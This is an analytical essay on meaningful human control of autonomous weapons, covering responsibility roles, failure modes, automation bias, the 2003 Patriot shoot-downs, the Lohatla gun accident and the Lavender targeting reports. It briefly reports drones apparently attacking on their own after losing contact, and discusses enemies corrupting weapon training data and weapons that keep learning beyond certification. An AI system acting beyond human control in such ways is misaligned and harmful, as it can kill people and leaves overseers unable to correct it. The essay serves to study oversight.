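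The normative reading also makes it harder to use tracking to determine who is responsible. If there are children in a building, the commander, the operator and the programmer all have a reason not to attack it, so a weapon that responds to this reason is not responding to any one of them in particular. This is a problem if all moral reasons apply equally to everyone, as classical utilitarians believe. Veluwenkamp sees three possible solutions. Defenders of tracking could deny that all reasons are shared, return to motivating reasons and find some other justification for the condition, or let tracing alone determine who is responsible. He prefers the last, which seems to have the fewest drawbacks. It also suits the fail-safe role, because a fail-safe actor has to stop an attack on a school even if his commander ordered it by mistake.

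### Accountability attractor and moral agency enactor

Horowitz and Scharre ask what a requirement of human control would add if a weapon already complied with the law of war. Two of their answers are accountability when something goes wrong and moral responsibility for decisions to use force. Amoroso and Tamburrini treat these as separate human roles, and say control is meaningful only if people fill both and also act as a fail-safe.

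In the role of accountability attractor, a human remains criminally responsible if the weapon breaks the law. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue for this role on the grounds that a court can convict someone of a war crime only if it can establish a mental element, such as intent or knowledge. Suppose an autonomous weapon attacks a column of refugees. The commander says she sent it to destroy tanks and could not have foreseen such a bizarre error of perception. The manufacturer, the programmers and the officials who reviewed the weapon say that they played limited parts and could not have tested it in every possible battle. If they are all telling the truth, there may be a "responsibility gap", with nobody to convict of an act that would have been a crime if a soldier had chosen the target.

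The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich proposes a test of whether a commander controls an outcome. She must be able to give an order that would lead to the outcome in all relevantly similar situations, and the outcome must not occur if she doesn't give it. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that she can be confident of passing this test only if the real battlefield resembles her picture of it. In a cluttered battle where other machines are also acting, that picture is likely to be incomplete.

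They also do not think that a state could fill the gap by paying for all the damage its weapons do. Compensation repairs a loss but does not declare, as a criminal conviction does, that someone did wrong. They quote the Nuremberg tribunal, which held that international crimes "are committed by men, not by abstract entities". Horowitz and Scharre give a real example of how a gap could arise. In 2003, during the Iraq war, American Patriot air-defence systems mistakenly shot down two friendly aircraft and killed those on board.

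Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, deny that responsibility gaps exist. They argue that sometimes nobody is to blame because the harm was an accident, and in other cases someone is to blame indirectly, as a drunk driver is. They think the real problem is a "control gap", in which a machine can cause harm without the moral control it ought to have or imitate. In their view, people have a duty to close such gaps because of the risk to others.

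This doesn't refute Amoroso and Tamburrini, who are concerned with criminal convictions rather than moral blame. A commander may deserve blame for using a weapon she had not bothered to understand, yet lack the intent or knowledge required for a war crime conviction. But Veluwenkamp and Hindriks are right that finding someone to punish would not make the weapon any safer.

The moral agency enactor ensures that decisions over life, body and property remain with a moral agent. Amoroso and Tamburrini rely on Sparrow, who builds on the philosopher Thomas Nagel. Sparrow says that people must acknowledge one another as persons even in war, and that a decision to kill must be compatible with this. If a weapon decides to attack, then in some fundamental sense nobody has decided whether the target should live or die, which Sparrow finds deeply disrespectful. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful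 Human Control* (2016), by Human Rights Watch and IHRC, a human rights clinic at Harvard, adds that humans should make such decisions because they have "prudential judgment", the ability to apply broad principles and past experience to a particular situation.

This role protects combatants as well as civilians, so it covers cases that the fail-safe role does not. A person who had to decide whether to shoot the girl with the goats might spare her even if she was a lawful target.

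Burri objects that a robot following its program is no more disrespectful than a lion hunting its prey. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that she reduces the taking of a life to a check on whether the target is legitimate. A simpler reply is that, unlike the lion, the weapon is sent by people, and the complaint about disrespect is about those people. But this reply also makes the human role easier to fill, because there is a human intention behind every launch. Amoroso and Tamburrini partly accept this. They allow limited autonomy where the weapon's life-and-death decisions remain traceable to human intentions, and they think a weapon that roams a complex battlefield unchecked for a long time is unlikely to qualify.

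### Which conditions serve which role

The lists are older than Amoroso and Tamburrini's 2021 paper, so matching their conditions to its three roles takes some interpretation.

| Condition | Proposed by | Fail-safe actor | Accountability attractor | Moral agency enactor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the target area | ICRAC | Needed to notice errors | Helps to prove knowledge | Needed to know who may die |
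| Active thought and time to deliberate | ICRAC | Needed to judge errors | Helps to prove intent | Central |
| Means of rapid abort | ICRAC | Central | Makes a failure to stop blameworthy | Allows the operator to spare someone |
| Informed, conscious decision to use the weapon | Horowitz and Scharre | Helps only before launch | Central | Depends on how specific the decision is |
| Tested weapon and trained operators | Horowitz and Scharre | Fewer errors, easier to recognise | Makes harm easier to foresee | Little effect |
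| Predictable, reliable and transparent technology | Roff and Moyes | Makes errors easier to recognise | Makes harm easier to foresee | Little effect |
| Potential for timely intervention | Roff and Moyes | Central if a human intervenes | Helps if a human can intervene | Helps if a human can intervene |
| Accountability to a standard | Roff and Moyes | Gives the operator a motive to take care | Central | Little effect |
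| Tracking | Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Leaves fewer errors to catch | Disputed | Helps if the reasons are human ones |
| Tracing | Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Little effect after launch | Central | Helps to connect the attack to a person |

A weapon can have a person in one role but not in another. If a commander knowingly launches an indiscriminate weapon that she cannot recall, she is the obvious person to prosecute, but nobody can stop the weapon from killing civilians. A sentry gun that fires at enemy soldiers unless an operator vetoes the shot has a fail-safe actor, because an alert operator can stop it from shooting a farmer. But if it kills a soldier while the operator is looking at another part of the screen, nobody decided to kill that soldier.

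### Blame without control

An operator can also be blamed for an attack he could not have stopped. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame for an accident and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it. For example, an air-defence operator might have two seconds to veto a mistaken shot. If he fails to react in time, the log will record that the system alerted him and that he did nothing, and the army can hold him accountable even though he never had a realistic chance to intervene.

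Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would not count this as meaningful control. They argue that criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, and that blaming people who lack these is unfair and may fail in court.

They would look for responsibility in earlier actions. Their example is an airline pilot whose collision-avoidance system takes over in split-second emergencies. Before he flies, the pilot should check that the aircraft will let him do what he ought to do, or have someone check it for him. If he neglects this, he may be responsible for a later collision even though he was helpless when it happened. If he did check but the designers had misunderstood their own system, the designers may be responsible instead. Designers also have a duty to make such checks possible. Roff and Moyes similarly want accountability to extend to the organisations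 that produce the technology.

This is a good answer for airline pilots but less so for soldiers. A soldier who finds that his console leaves him no time to intervene usually cannot refuse his shift. The duty to check should therefore fall mainly on whoever can withdraw the weapon from service.

### What the fail-safe role needs

A fail-safe actor does not need everything on these lists. He can prevent a mistaken attack even if no court could have punished him for letting it happen. But he does need all of the following:

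- Information: he must be able to see something that distinguishes a wrong target from a right one. Amoroso and Tamburrini want designers to give operators an understandable picture of what the machine is processing, and an account of why it intends to attack.
- Understanding: he must know what the weapon does badly. If he knew that its software identified wolves by the snow behind them, he would distrust it in winter.
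- Time: he must be able to notice the error, make up his mind and act before the weapon strikes.
- Authority: he must be allowed to stop the attack himself. If a corporal sees a school bus on his screen but has to telephone a colonel for permission, the call may take longer than the missile. ICRAC's 2014 conditions do not mention authority.
- A working means to stop: his command must reach the weapon and take effect. An abort button does not help if the enemy has jammed the radio link.

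## The failures an operator has to catch

How well an operator can act as a fail-safe depends on what has gone wrong. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, measures the danger of a failing machine by the damage it could do before a human corrects it. A faulty thermostat can run all day while its owner is at work and do little harm, but a faulty gun can kill a row of people in a second or two. Some failures are also easier to see than others, and the most visible ones are sometimes the fastest.

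### Misrecognition

The weapon may mistake something else for a target and attack it. It might take a bus for a troop carrier, or a friendly aircraft for an enemy missile, as American Patriot batteries did in 2003. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the American policy group ARI, explains why modern software often gives no warning of such mistakes. A program trained on examples works well on similar pictures but can do much worse on others, so one trained on aerial pictures of Houston may perform badly over Russia or Germany. It will still report its wrong answers with confidence. ARI thinks nobody can rely on operators to spot these errors consistently in real time.

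*Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) tests recognition software on 15 types of military vehicle, with only 24 training pictures of each. The test pictures include vehicles under branches, netting and multi-spectral camouflage. The vehicles mostly remain clearly visible, so the main difficulty is telling them apart rather than finding them. Six of the types have similar barrels, turrets, hulls and tracks.

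Mistaking one enemy howitzer for another harms no civilians, although mistaking a friendly howitzer for an enemy one could kill its crew. A test of the errors a fail-safe actor most needs to catch would have to include buses, tractors and ambulances. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) comes closer to this. It looks for systematic errors, which software keeps making under the same conditions, and some of its pictures show civilian vehicles, bad weather and small objects. Its military pictures have less varied backgrounds than its pictures of dog breeds, so software trained on them could learn to rely on the background, like the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow. If testers find such an error, they can at least warn operators about it.

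How the software gets worse also matters. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) tests versions of CLIP, an image-recognition model, on partly hidden vehicles to see whether such models fail gradually or collapse at a certain point. An operator could learn to distrust software that gets steadily worse as smoke thickens, but a sudden collapse would surprise him.

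Silva (2026), in *A Benchmark for Vehicle Attribute Classification in Cross-Domain Surveillance Scenarios*, tested classification software using 84,835 pictures of civilian vehicles from seven Brazilian datasets. Performance fell substantially when the pictures were of a different kind from those the software was trained on, and this difference affected performance more than the choice of model did. If the same holds for weapons, an army can't solve the problem just by switching models, and its operators need to know what kind of pictures the software was trained on.

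These tests, too, measure only software. When the software labels a distant smudge "tank", an operator may have no better evidence than the label.

### A scene that changes after activation

A weapon can identify its target correctly and still make an unlawful attack because circumstances have changed since a human activated it. A family may have taken shelter beside a targeted tank, or a soldier may have dropped his rifle and raised his hands. The law protects a soldier who surrenders, but he may look much the same as before to a sensor that registers body heat and movement. In both cases, the weapon correctly identifies the target with full confidence and attacks.

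Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that commanders can use planning to exercise some control over attacks on known targets, but not over attacks on targets of opportunity, which appear while the weapon is searching.

An operator can help more in this situation than in most others. He only has to see the family and know what raised hands mean, which he can do even if he is no better than the software at recognising tanks. But he needs a live picture of the surroundings, which some weapons cannot give him. Even over a perfect link, the radar signals that a Harpy picks up would not show him the hospital next door. He would have to learn about it from another drone or from troops nearby.

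Devitt imagines a drone that normally identifies targets with its own camera, a human operator and separate intelligence reports. If it loses communications and has only the camera, it may no longer have enough evidence to attack and may have to withdraw. This would protect the surrendering soldier, but it would also let the enemy defeat the drone by jamming it. Armies are unlikely to accept that easily, because jamming is, in ARI's view, the strongest military reason for autonomy.

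### Deception

An enemy can deliberately cause errors by disguising what the sensors detect, interfering with signals or corrupting the software's training data. The weapon may then attack a decoy, fail to attack a real target or strike something it should not. Scharre's worst case is mass fratricide, in which large numbers of weapons attack their own side.

Deception makes test results less useful. If a weapon misidentifies one object in a thousand during trials, that rate applies to objects that weren't meant to fool it. An enemy who learns what fools it can use the same trick repeatedly, and every weapon with the same software is likely to make the same mistake.

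An operator with an independent source of information may see through a deception, but the deception may also fool him. The enemy has a reason to deceive an operator who has the power to stop attacks. In Devitt's story of the soldier in a tank, the enemy uses the hijacked surveillance feed to show her civilians in front of a military target so that she will hold her fire. Real civilians happen to be walking past, so she is right to hold it, but only by luck. If they had not been there, holding her fire would have been a false abort.

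### Runaway and the Lohatla accident

In a runaway, a weapon stops responding to its controls or settings because a part has broken or its software has malfunctioned. Scharre's extreme example is an autonomous weapon that keeps attacking the wrong targets until its magazine is empty. Anyone nearby would notice, but they might not be able to stop the weapon in time.

An accident at the South African army's training centre at Lohatla on 12 October 2007 shows how little time an operator can have to catch a failure. The defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, described it to parliament in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (2007). Eight Oerlikon 35 mm anti-aircraft guns stood in a line, 20 metres apart, to fire at ground targets 1,500 to 2,000 metres away. Two days earlier, another battery had done the same exercise without trouble, firing 500 to 800 rounds from each of its eight guns.

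The crews had set the guns to manual, so they aimed each barrel and clamped it in position. In electric mode, the alternative, the barrels move within boundaries set in a computer. The gun at the right-hand end had a stoppage, and technicians repaired it while the others went on firing, which Lekota called normal drill. When its crew resumed firing, the gun swung all the way to the left and one barrel fired 15 to 20 shells down the line, killing nine soldiers and injuring 15.

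Accounts of the burst differ. Lekota's written statement puts its length at under a second, and *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (Mail & Guardian, 2007), a report of his speech, puts it at an eighth of a second. Both figures look too short, because one barrel of this gun normally fires about 550 rounds a minute and would need roughly two seconds to fire 15 to 20 shells. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) gives eight shells in two seconds. Even in two seconds, hardly anyone could have seen the barrel move, understood what was happening and stopped the gun.

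Mail & Guardian's *Female officer tried to stop deadly cannon* (2007), published the day after the accident, describes an officer who tried to stop the gun and failed. It also reports that the gun fired hundreds of shells until it had emptied its 250-round twin magazine, which contradicts the official count. Firing that many would have taken many seconds, long enough for somebody to attempt a rescue.

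The cause is also in dispute. ITWeb reported early on that the army was investigating a possible software glitch, and Time described "robotic cannons" that could acquire their own targets. But in January 2008, Lekota announced that a board of inquiry had found a mechanical failure. According to Semono's news report *Lekota* (2008), a connection between the hand-motor selector and the gearbox that turns the gun had broken. A pin had already failed on a similar gun in another country, but the manufacturer had not told South Africa. Ten of the army's 48 guns had sheared pins, and the board recommended a redesign.

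The board and the police both ruled out negligence. Richard Young, a defence technology specialist whom Engelbrecht interviewed, was sure they were wrong. His information suggested that the end-stops, which would have kept the gun from turning beyond a set arc and cut off its electrical and hydraulic systems, were not in place. The opposition politician Pieter Groenewald asked why the gun's static safety pins had not held it. Outsiders could not settle the matter because the army did not release the full report. A ministry spokesman quoted in Mail & Guardian's *Row brews over Lohatla shooting report* (2008) thought its release was unlikely, and Groenewald was still demanding it under a later minister, according to Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT*.

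The accident is poor evidence about autonomous targeting, since according to the official account a human crew had aimed the gun by hand. But it shows that human approval offers no protection against a runaway of this kind. The crew meant to fire at a target in front of them and would have approved the burst if anyone had asked. The army might have saved the nine soldiers only by acting before the gun fired. It could have inspected the pins, made sure the end-stops were in place, or kept everyone out of the gun's reach until the technicians had tested their repair.

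A software fault could affect more weapons than a broken pin. Only ten of the 48 guns had sheared pins, but a programming error would have been present in every gun that ran the program. Scharre warns that large numbers of autonomous weapons could fail simultaneously for this reason. If they did, an operator who stopped one weapon would not have stopped the others.

### Interactions between automated systems

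Two automated systems can both work correctly and together do something that nobody wanted. Suppose two hostile countries guard their border with guns that automatically return fire. One gun shoots at a stray drone, the gun opposite registers the shells as an attack and fires back, and the exchange continues. Each operator sees his own weapon responding to incoming fire, as it should, and has a good reason not to stop it.

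Testing cannot rule this out. Scharre argues that the parts of a complex weapon can interact with one another and with their surroundings in too many ways to test them all. He applies the idea of "normal accidents", which holds that accidents are inevitable in systems that are complex and tightly coupled, meaning that one event quickly sets off the next. Better testing makes these accidents rarer but cannot eliminate them. Enemies also keep their software secret from each other, so nobody can test the two guns together. A senior officer who can see the whole border is more likely than either operator to recognise the pattern, but she can intervene only if the exchange lasts long enough.

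### Weapons that keep learning

Most machine-learning systems are static, meaning they learn from a fixed set of data. A continual-learning system keeps updating itself with new data after deployment. In Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, the researcher Ayeza Areej explains why this is a problem for certification. Developers can test a static weapon in known conditions, find its weaknesses and let commanders judge whether it is reliable enough. If a weapon keeps learning after it is certified, the certificate may no longer describe how it behaves. An enemy may also manipulate the data it learns from.

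Suppose enemy troops start travelling in delivery vans, and the weapon gradually learns to treat all delivery vans as military vehicles. An operator who sees it pick out one harmless van will probably think it has made an ordinary mistake. The change only shows up over many attacks, so analysts who compare the weapon's decisions from month to month are more likely to find it. What the operator has learned about the weapon's weaknesses also goes out of date. If the weapon learns from the attacks that operators allow, each mistake they miss will train it to make the same mistake again.

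Areej wants clear limits on where and when such weapons can operate, continuous monitoring, and reliable ways to deactivate or reassess them. Armies could also update the weapons only at base and retest them before each return to service, although the weapons would then adapt more slowly. The problem does not seem to have arisen yet. Areej discusses the Zaporizhzhia strike and a report that ten Ukrainian drones attacked Russian soldiers on their own after losing contact, but says neither case involved AI adapting to battlefield data.

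### Fault, expected error and unlawful order

"Malfunction" can refer to three different things, and an operator can guard against some better than others. Suppose a weapon designed to attack military trucks destroys a baker's van. If a cracked lens distorted the image, the weapon had a fault, because it was not working as designed. If the weapon was working as designed but tests had shown that it mistakes one van in 200 for a military truck, the strike was an expected error. If the commander knew that bakers used the road and ordered the weapon to attack every vehicle on it, the weapon correctly carried out an unlawful order.

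A fail-safe actor is most useful against a fault. He can notice that the weapon is behaving unusually and shut it down, which ends the danger and lets someone repair it. The fault at Lohatla was too fast for this, but many faults are slower.

An operator can only reduce expected errors, because no repair removes them. After he catches one, the weapon is just as likely to mistake the next van for a military truck. Its behaviour doesn't look unusual when it makes such a mistake, so he has to judge every target afresh, and some vans will look like military trucks to him too. If he catches six of ten such mistakes, he has done well, but the weapon still destroys four vans. Amoroso and Tamburrini justify the fail-safe role with mistakes of this kind, such as taking a turtle for a rifle.

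Expected errors may also be more common than the tests suggest. Devitt describes a soldier who correctly believes that someone is a civilian, but only because Médecins Sans Frontières is helping him. The organisation also helps combatants, so the soldier is right by luck. A weapon could pass its trials by luck in the same way if it recognised the sand behind the tanks instead of the tanks themselves, and its measured error rate would then be a poor guide to how often it would err elsewhere.

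A fail-safe actor who shares the commander's intent offers no protection against an unlawful order. Scharre defines failure as behaviour that does not match the human operator's intentions. By that definition, a weapon that massacres a village on command is working correctly, and it would fail only by not carrying out the order. An operator who wants the villagers dead has no reason to stop it. A horrified operator might stop it, but the villagers would then be relying on his conscience, which they would need just as much if the weapon were perfectly reliable. The threat of prosecution may deter the commander, which is a reason to have an accountability attractor as well.

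The same failure can fall into different categories depending on what people know about the weapon. The broken pin at Lohatla was a fault the South African army had not expected. If the army had kept using the guns after finding ten with sheared pins, the next such accident would have been an expected error. Similarly, a commander who learns that a weapon mistakes one civilian van in three for a military truck, and still sends it down a busy road, can hardly blame a malfunction. She has arguably ordered an indiscriminate attack. The operator may know none of this, because in each case he sees only a van on his screen that the weapon is about to hit.

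## Noticing an error and overruling the machine

To save the van, the operator has to notice that something may be wrong and then trust his own judgement over the machine's. Either step can fail. An operator who has stopped watching the screen won't notice anything, while one who sees a bakery's name on the side of the supposed military truck may assume that the software has information he doesn't.

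### What the display has to show

If the screen shows only a box around a vehicle and the word "hostile", the operator has no basis for disagreeing. He needs to know what the weapon has selected, what evidence the software used, how certain the classification is, and who is nearby.

Suppose the software has classified a vehicle as a rocket launcher because of its outline. If the display highlights the part of the outline behind this classification and shows a camera picture beside it, the operator can see that the "launch tube" is the ladder on a fire engine. The display should also show what evidence is missing. An aircraft that doesn't answer a radio challenge may be hostile, or it may be friendly and have a broken transponder. The operator can't judge what the silence means unless he knows whether his own equipment sent the right challenge.

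A certainty score helps only if it is calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten of the objects scored at 90 per cent are labelled correctly. ARI warns that software reports its wrong answers with confidence, which suggests that the scores are least reliable in unfamiliar surroundings, where the operator most needs them. It may be more useful to display the second most likely label as well. An operator who reads "rocket launcher, possibly fire engine" knows what to look for.

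Firlej and Taeihagh report that US policy requires a weapon to break off an attack or ask for more human input if it cannot complete the attack as its operator intended. This helps when the software has low confidence in its identification of a target, but nothing triggers the request if it misidentifies a fire engine as a rocket launcher with high confidence.

To see who is nearby, the operator needs an image of the surroundings that shows the blast radius and the time it was taken. The time matters because a street that was empty four minutes ago may be full of people now.

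The operator also has to take all this in quickly. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the US Army's Patriot air-defence system for more than 35 years, observes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that automation often gives operators less to do from moment to moment but more indicators to watch. If a display buries the missing radio reply among forty other readings, the operator is hardly better off than if the display had left it out. Designers should therefore put the evidence against an attack where he will see it first.

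### Long watches and large fleets

Even a perfect display doesn't help an operator who isn't paying attention. After Patriot crews shot down two allied aircraft in 2003, the general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Hawley doubts that anyone can do this reliably. Watching for a rare event is hard mental work, and people can't keep it up for long when nothing unusual happens. A long run of correct decisions by the machine also makes them stop checking it. When something goes wrong, they are slow to notice and then need time to work out what is happening. By then they may also have lost some of the skill they need to take over. He calls reliable supervision of a complex automated system "an unreasonable performance expectation" in many respects.

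Making a weapon more reliable can therefore make its operator less likely to notice its errors. If a sentry gun misidentifies something every day, the soldier watching it stays suspicious, but if it errs only once a year, he probably won't be looking when it happens. Shorter shifts would help. Armies could also insert fake targets into the display to keep operators alert, as airports do with images of guns on baggage scanners, but they would have to be very sure that the weapon could not fire at them.

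Attention also limits how many weapons one person can supervise. Robotics researchers estimate the number, which they call fan-out, with a simple formula:

fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can run acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to deal with it. If he can leave each drone alone for 60 seconds and needs 15 seconds to check it, he can check four others before returning to the first, so the formula gives 60 ÷ 15 + 1 = 5 drones. But if he also has to wait 15 seconds during each check, perhaps for a picture to load, each check takes 30 seconds and he can supervise only 60 ÷ 30 + 1 = 3.

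These figures are too optimistic for an operator with a veto. If a drone can select a target and strike it within five seconds, he can't safely neglect it any longer than that. The formula then gives 5 ÷ 15 + 1, or about 1.3, so he can supervise one drone, and even that one may strike before he has finished checking it. Fan-out also assumes that the drones need his attention one at a time. If five of them find targets at once and he spends 15 seconds on each, he reaches the last one after a minute. A drone that attacks unless he vetoes it will have struck long before then, while one that needs his approval will still be circling.

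### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

An operator who has noticed a possible error still has to decide whether to believe the machine. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two ways of getting this wrong: automation bias, and algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice despite evidence that they should follow it. When the operator is the fail-safe, automation bias lets mistaken attacks go ahead and algorithm aversion leads to false aborts.

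Horowitz and Kahn ran a survey experiment with 9,000 members of the public, 1,000 from each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which the aircraft was partly or wholly obscured and they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify it. In most of these rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested and trained or as still in training.

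Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. This figure understates how readily they deferred, because they had no reason to change an answer that matched the advice. If the advice was right and wrong equally often, it differed from their answer in about half the rounds, so they may have deferred in nearly half of those.

Participants who knew very little about AI changed their answer about 20 per cent of the time when the advice came from an algorithm. The rate was 25 per cent among those who knew somewhat more and 16 per cent among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn explain this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. The differences are modest, and people who know about AI may differ from others in ways the survey did not measure. Participants who had identified every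 practice aircraft correctly changed their answer on the algorithm's advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who had identified none.

Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public can stand in for soldiers here, because fairly junior personnel would do this job and there is no reason to expect them to do it differently from the public. Their data cast some doubt on this. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, and guessing would have produced 2.5. Someone who can barely do the task has good reason to take advice, but a trained aircraft spotter who takes it may be discarding good information.

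Trained people can also follow a machine's errors. The Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know* describes an experiment that compared flight crews who had automated cues with crews who had only a paper checklist. When the cues were wrong, crews with the cues followed the mistaken course more often and talked to each other less before deciding. A second person may therefore add less protection than one would hope.

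Researchers have only recently begun to test military personnel. According to Defense One (2026), a team from two American universities and the US Military Academy compared 236 West Point cadets with 702 demographically similar members of the public. One hypothesis was that the pressures of battle would make soldiers more likely to trust faulty advice from a machine.

A larger study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), found the opposite tendency. In its two experiments, 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close replica of a real AI system that helps choose targets. They showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when an attack would cause a lot of collateral damage, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). One of the researchers, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026), adds that participants approved strikes more readily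 when the information came from human intelligence officers. The researcher also complains that people often assert automation bias in targeting without evidence.

This is the best reason to doubt that soldiers simply obey machines. But it doesn't show that they would make good fail-safe actors, because someone who trusts a machine less than a colleague may still be unable to tell its good advice from its bad. The participants were also deciding in an experiment, whereas a soldier who has watched a system get hundreds of targets right may lose his initial suspicion. Hawley's account of complacency is about people who have worked with a system for a long time.

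### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet, killing three airmen. A Patriot crew can use the system in semi-automatic mode, where they must approve each shot, or in automatic mode, where they can only veto shots.

On the night of 22 March 2003, as the Tornado began its descent towards its base in Kuwait, a symbol on a Patriot crew's screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was flying straight at them. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, attributes the mistake partly to the criteria in the Patriot's computer. These were broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just the threat from Iraq, and the descending Tornado met them.

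The crew's one obvious check was "identification friend or foe" (IFF), in which a military aircraft's transponder answers a coded radio challenge. Their equipment challenged the aircraft and got no reply. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure, which the airmen didn't know about. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery did not have it loaded. The crew also lacked a full picture of the airspace, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery.

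They therefore had little chance of noticing the error, because the missing reply seemed to confirm that the object was a missile and nothing on the screen contradicted that.

Accounts differ on how long the crew had to decide. The Ministry of Defence gives about one minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than 10 seconds. The Cove, an Australian Army website, puts the time from classification to the Tornado's destruction at three minutes. These figures may cover different intervals. The British inquiry found that if the crew had held their fire, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But waiting could have killed them if the target had really been a missile. Their training had also taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

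According to American Forces Press Service (2004), the US investigation found that the crew had fired in perceived self-defence and within the rules, and had not been negligent. The British inquiry blamed a combination of failures, including the rules of engagement, the crew's training and how planners had routed the aircraft.

After the Tornado's loss, commanders tried to add a human check. According to Hawley, they kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look. This arrangement contributed to the loss of the Hornet on 2 April. Radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and the officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. He meant only to prepare, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found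 no ballistic missile and hit the Hornet.

US Central Command gave a different account. According to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), it concluded that two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the Hornet for an Iraqi missile. Each report made the others more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch. On Hawley's account, the officer didn't understand what his order would do, whereas Central Command's findings suggest that several people took agreement between similar systems for independent confirmation. Agreement between two Patriot radars is weak evidence when both are vulnerable to the same kind of error.

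An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not stopped the missile after launch. Hawley thought the recommendation reflected hindsight bias, and Central Command said nobody would face discipline.

Better information about the system's weaknesses might have made the crews more suspicious. Hawley reports that tests had repeatedly shown the Patriot misclassifying aircraft, but the crews' training did not cover this. Riggs (2004), a journalist who accompanied a Patriot battery during the war, found that a unit in Jordan had seen similar problems beforehand and that nobody had alerted the operators. A US Department of Defense history describes similar problems in the 1991 Gulf War, when airport radars, jamming equipment and surveillance aircraft created false targets. Computers initially controlled the Patriots' fire in that war, but units later switched to manual firing.

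Even if the system had been very accurate, the crews' trust in it would have been excessive, because real missiles were so rare. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights in 30 days and nine ballistic missiles that Patriots engaged. If the system had mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have shown about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and nearly a third of the "missiles" on the screen would have been friendly aircraft. American Patriots actually fired at 11 objects, two of which were friendly.

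The same board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success because none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. That success is a reason not to make crews hesitate over every decision. But the board also concluded that the operating protocol, designed for heavy missile attacks, was poorly suited to this war. It recommended giving operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training.

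After the Hornet was shot down, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire even in self-defence, and they fired no more missiles during the war. Hawley reports that the Army later added oversight of firing decisions and taught crews to question the system's classifications, but did not substantially lengthen their training or keep them in the job long enough to become truly proficient. In a 2006 test of software meant to fix the problems, crews again shot at simulated friendly aircraft far too often, and similar incidents were still occurring in tests when Hawley wrote in 2017.

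The problem extends beyond Patriot. In December 2024, an American warship shot down a Navy Super Hornet over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a Houthi missile, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*. Both airmen ejected safely.

### Approving targets in large numbers

A person can also approve mistaken attacks because there are too many proposed attacks to check properly. The best-known examples involve decision aids, which propose targets for people to attack by other means. These aids are not autonomous weapons, but approving their proposals is much the same task as approving a weapon's shots.

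In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected members of armed groups. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that officers sometimes spent only about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, although they knew that about 10 per cent of the system's identifications were wrong. Officers also described pressure from superiors to produce more targets.

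If this account is accurate, the officers' check could catch hardly any of the errors that mattered. About ten of every 100 people Lavender marked would have been mistakes. An officer who checked their sex would reject the women among them but approve a male policeman or a male relative with a similar name. More time would not have helped unless the officer also had evidence about whether the man belonged to an armed group.

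The Israeli military denied that it uses AI to identify terrorists. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack, and said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the requirements of international law. The existence of this rule doesn't show that officers followed it, but the accounts of six anonymous officers can't establish how common the 20-second checks were.

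The officers' accounts seem to conflict with *Black Box Warfare*, in which Israeli personnel were reluctant to accept a machine's advice. Both could be true, because the participants in the experiments had no superior demanding more targets, and someone who distrusts a system may still approve its proposals if rejecting them causes trouble.

US Central Command claimed that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their operation against Iran in early 2026, and Areej writes in Homeland Security Newswire that AI-assisted systems helped them strike at this pace. The command's head, Admiral Brad Cooper, said in March 2026 that humans would always make the final decisions about what to shoot and when.

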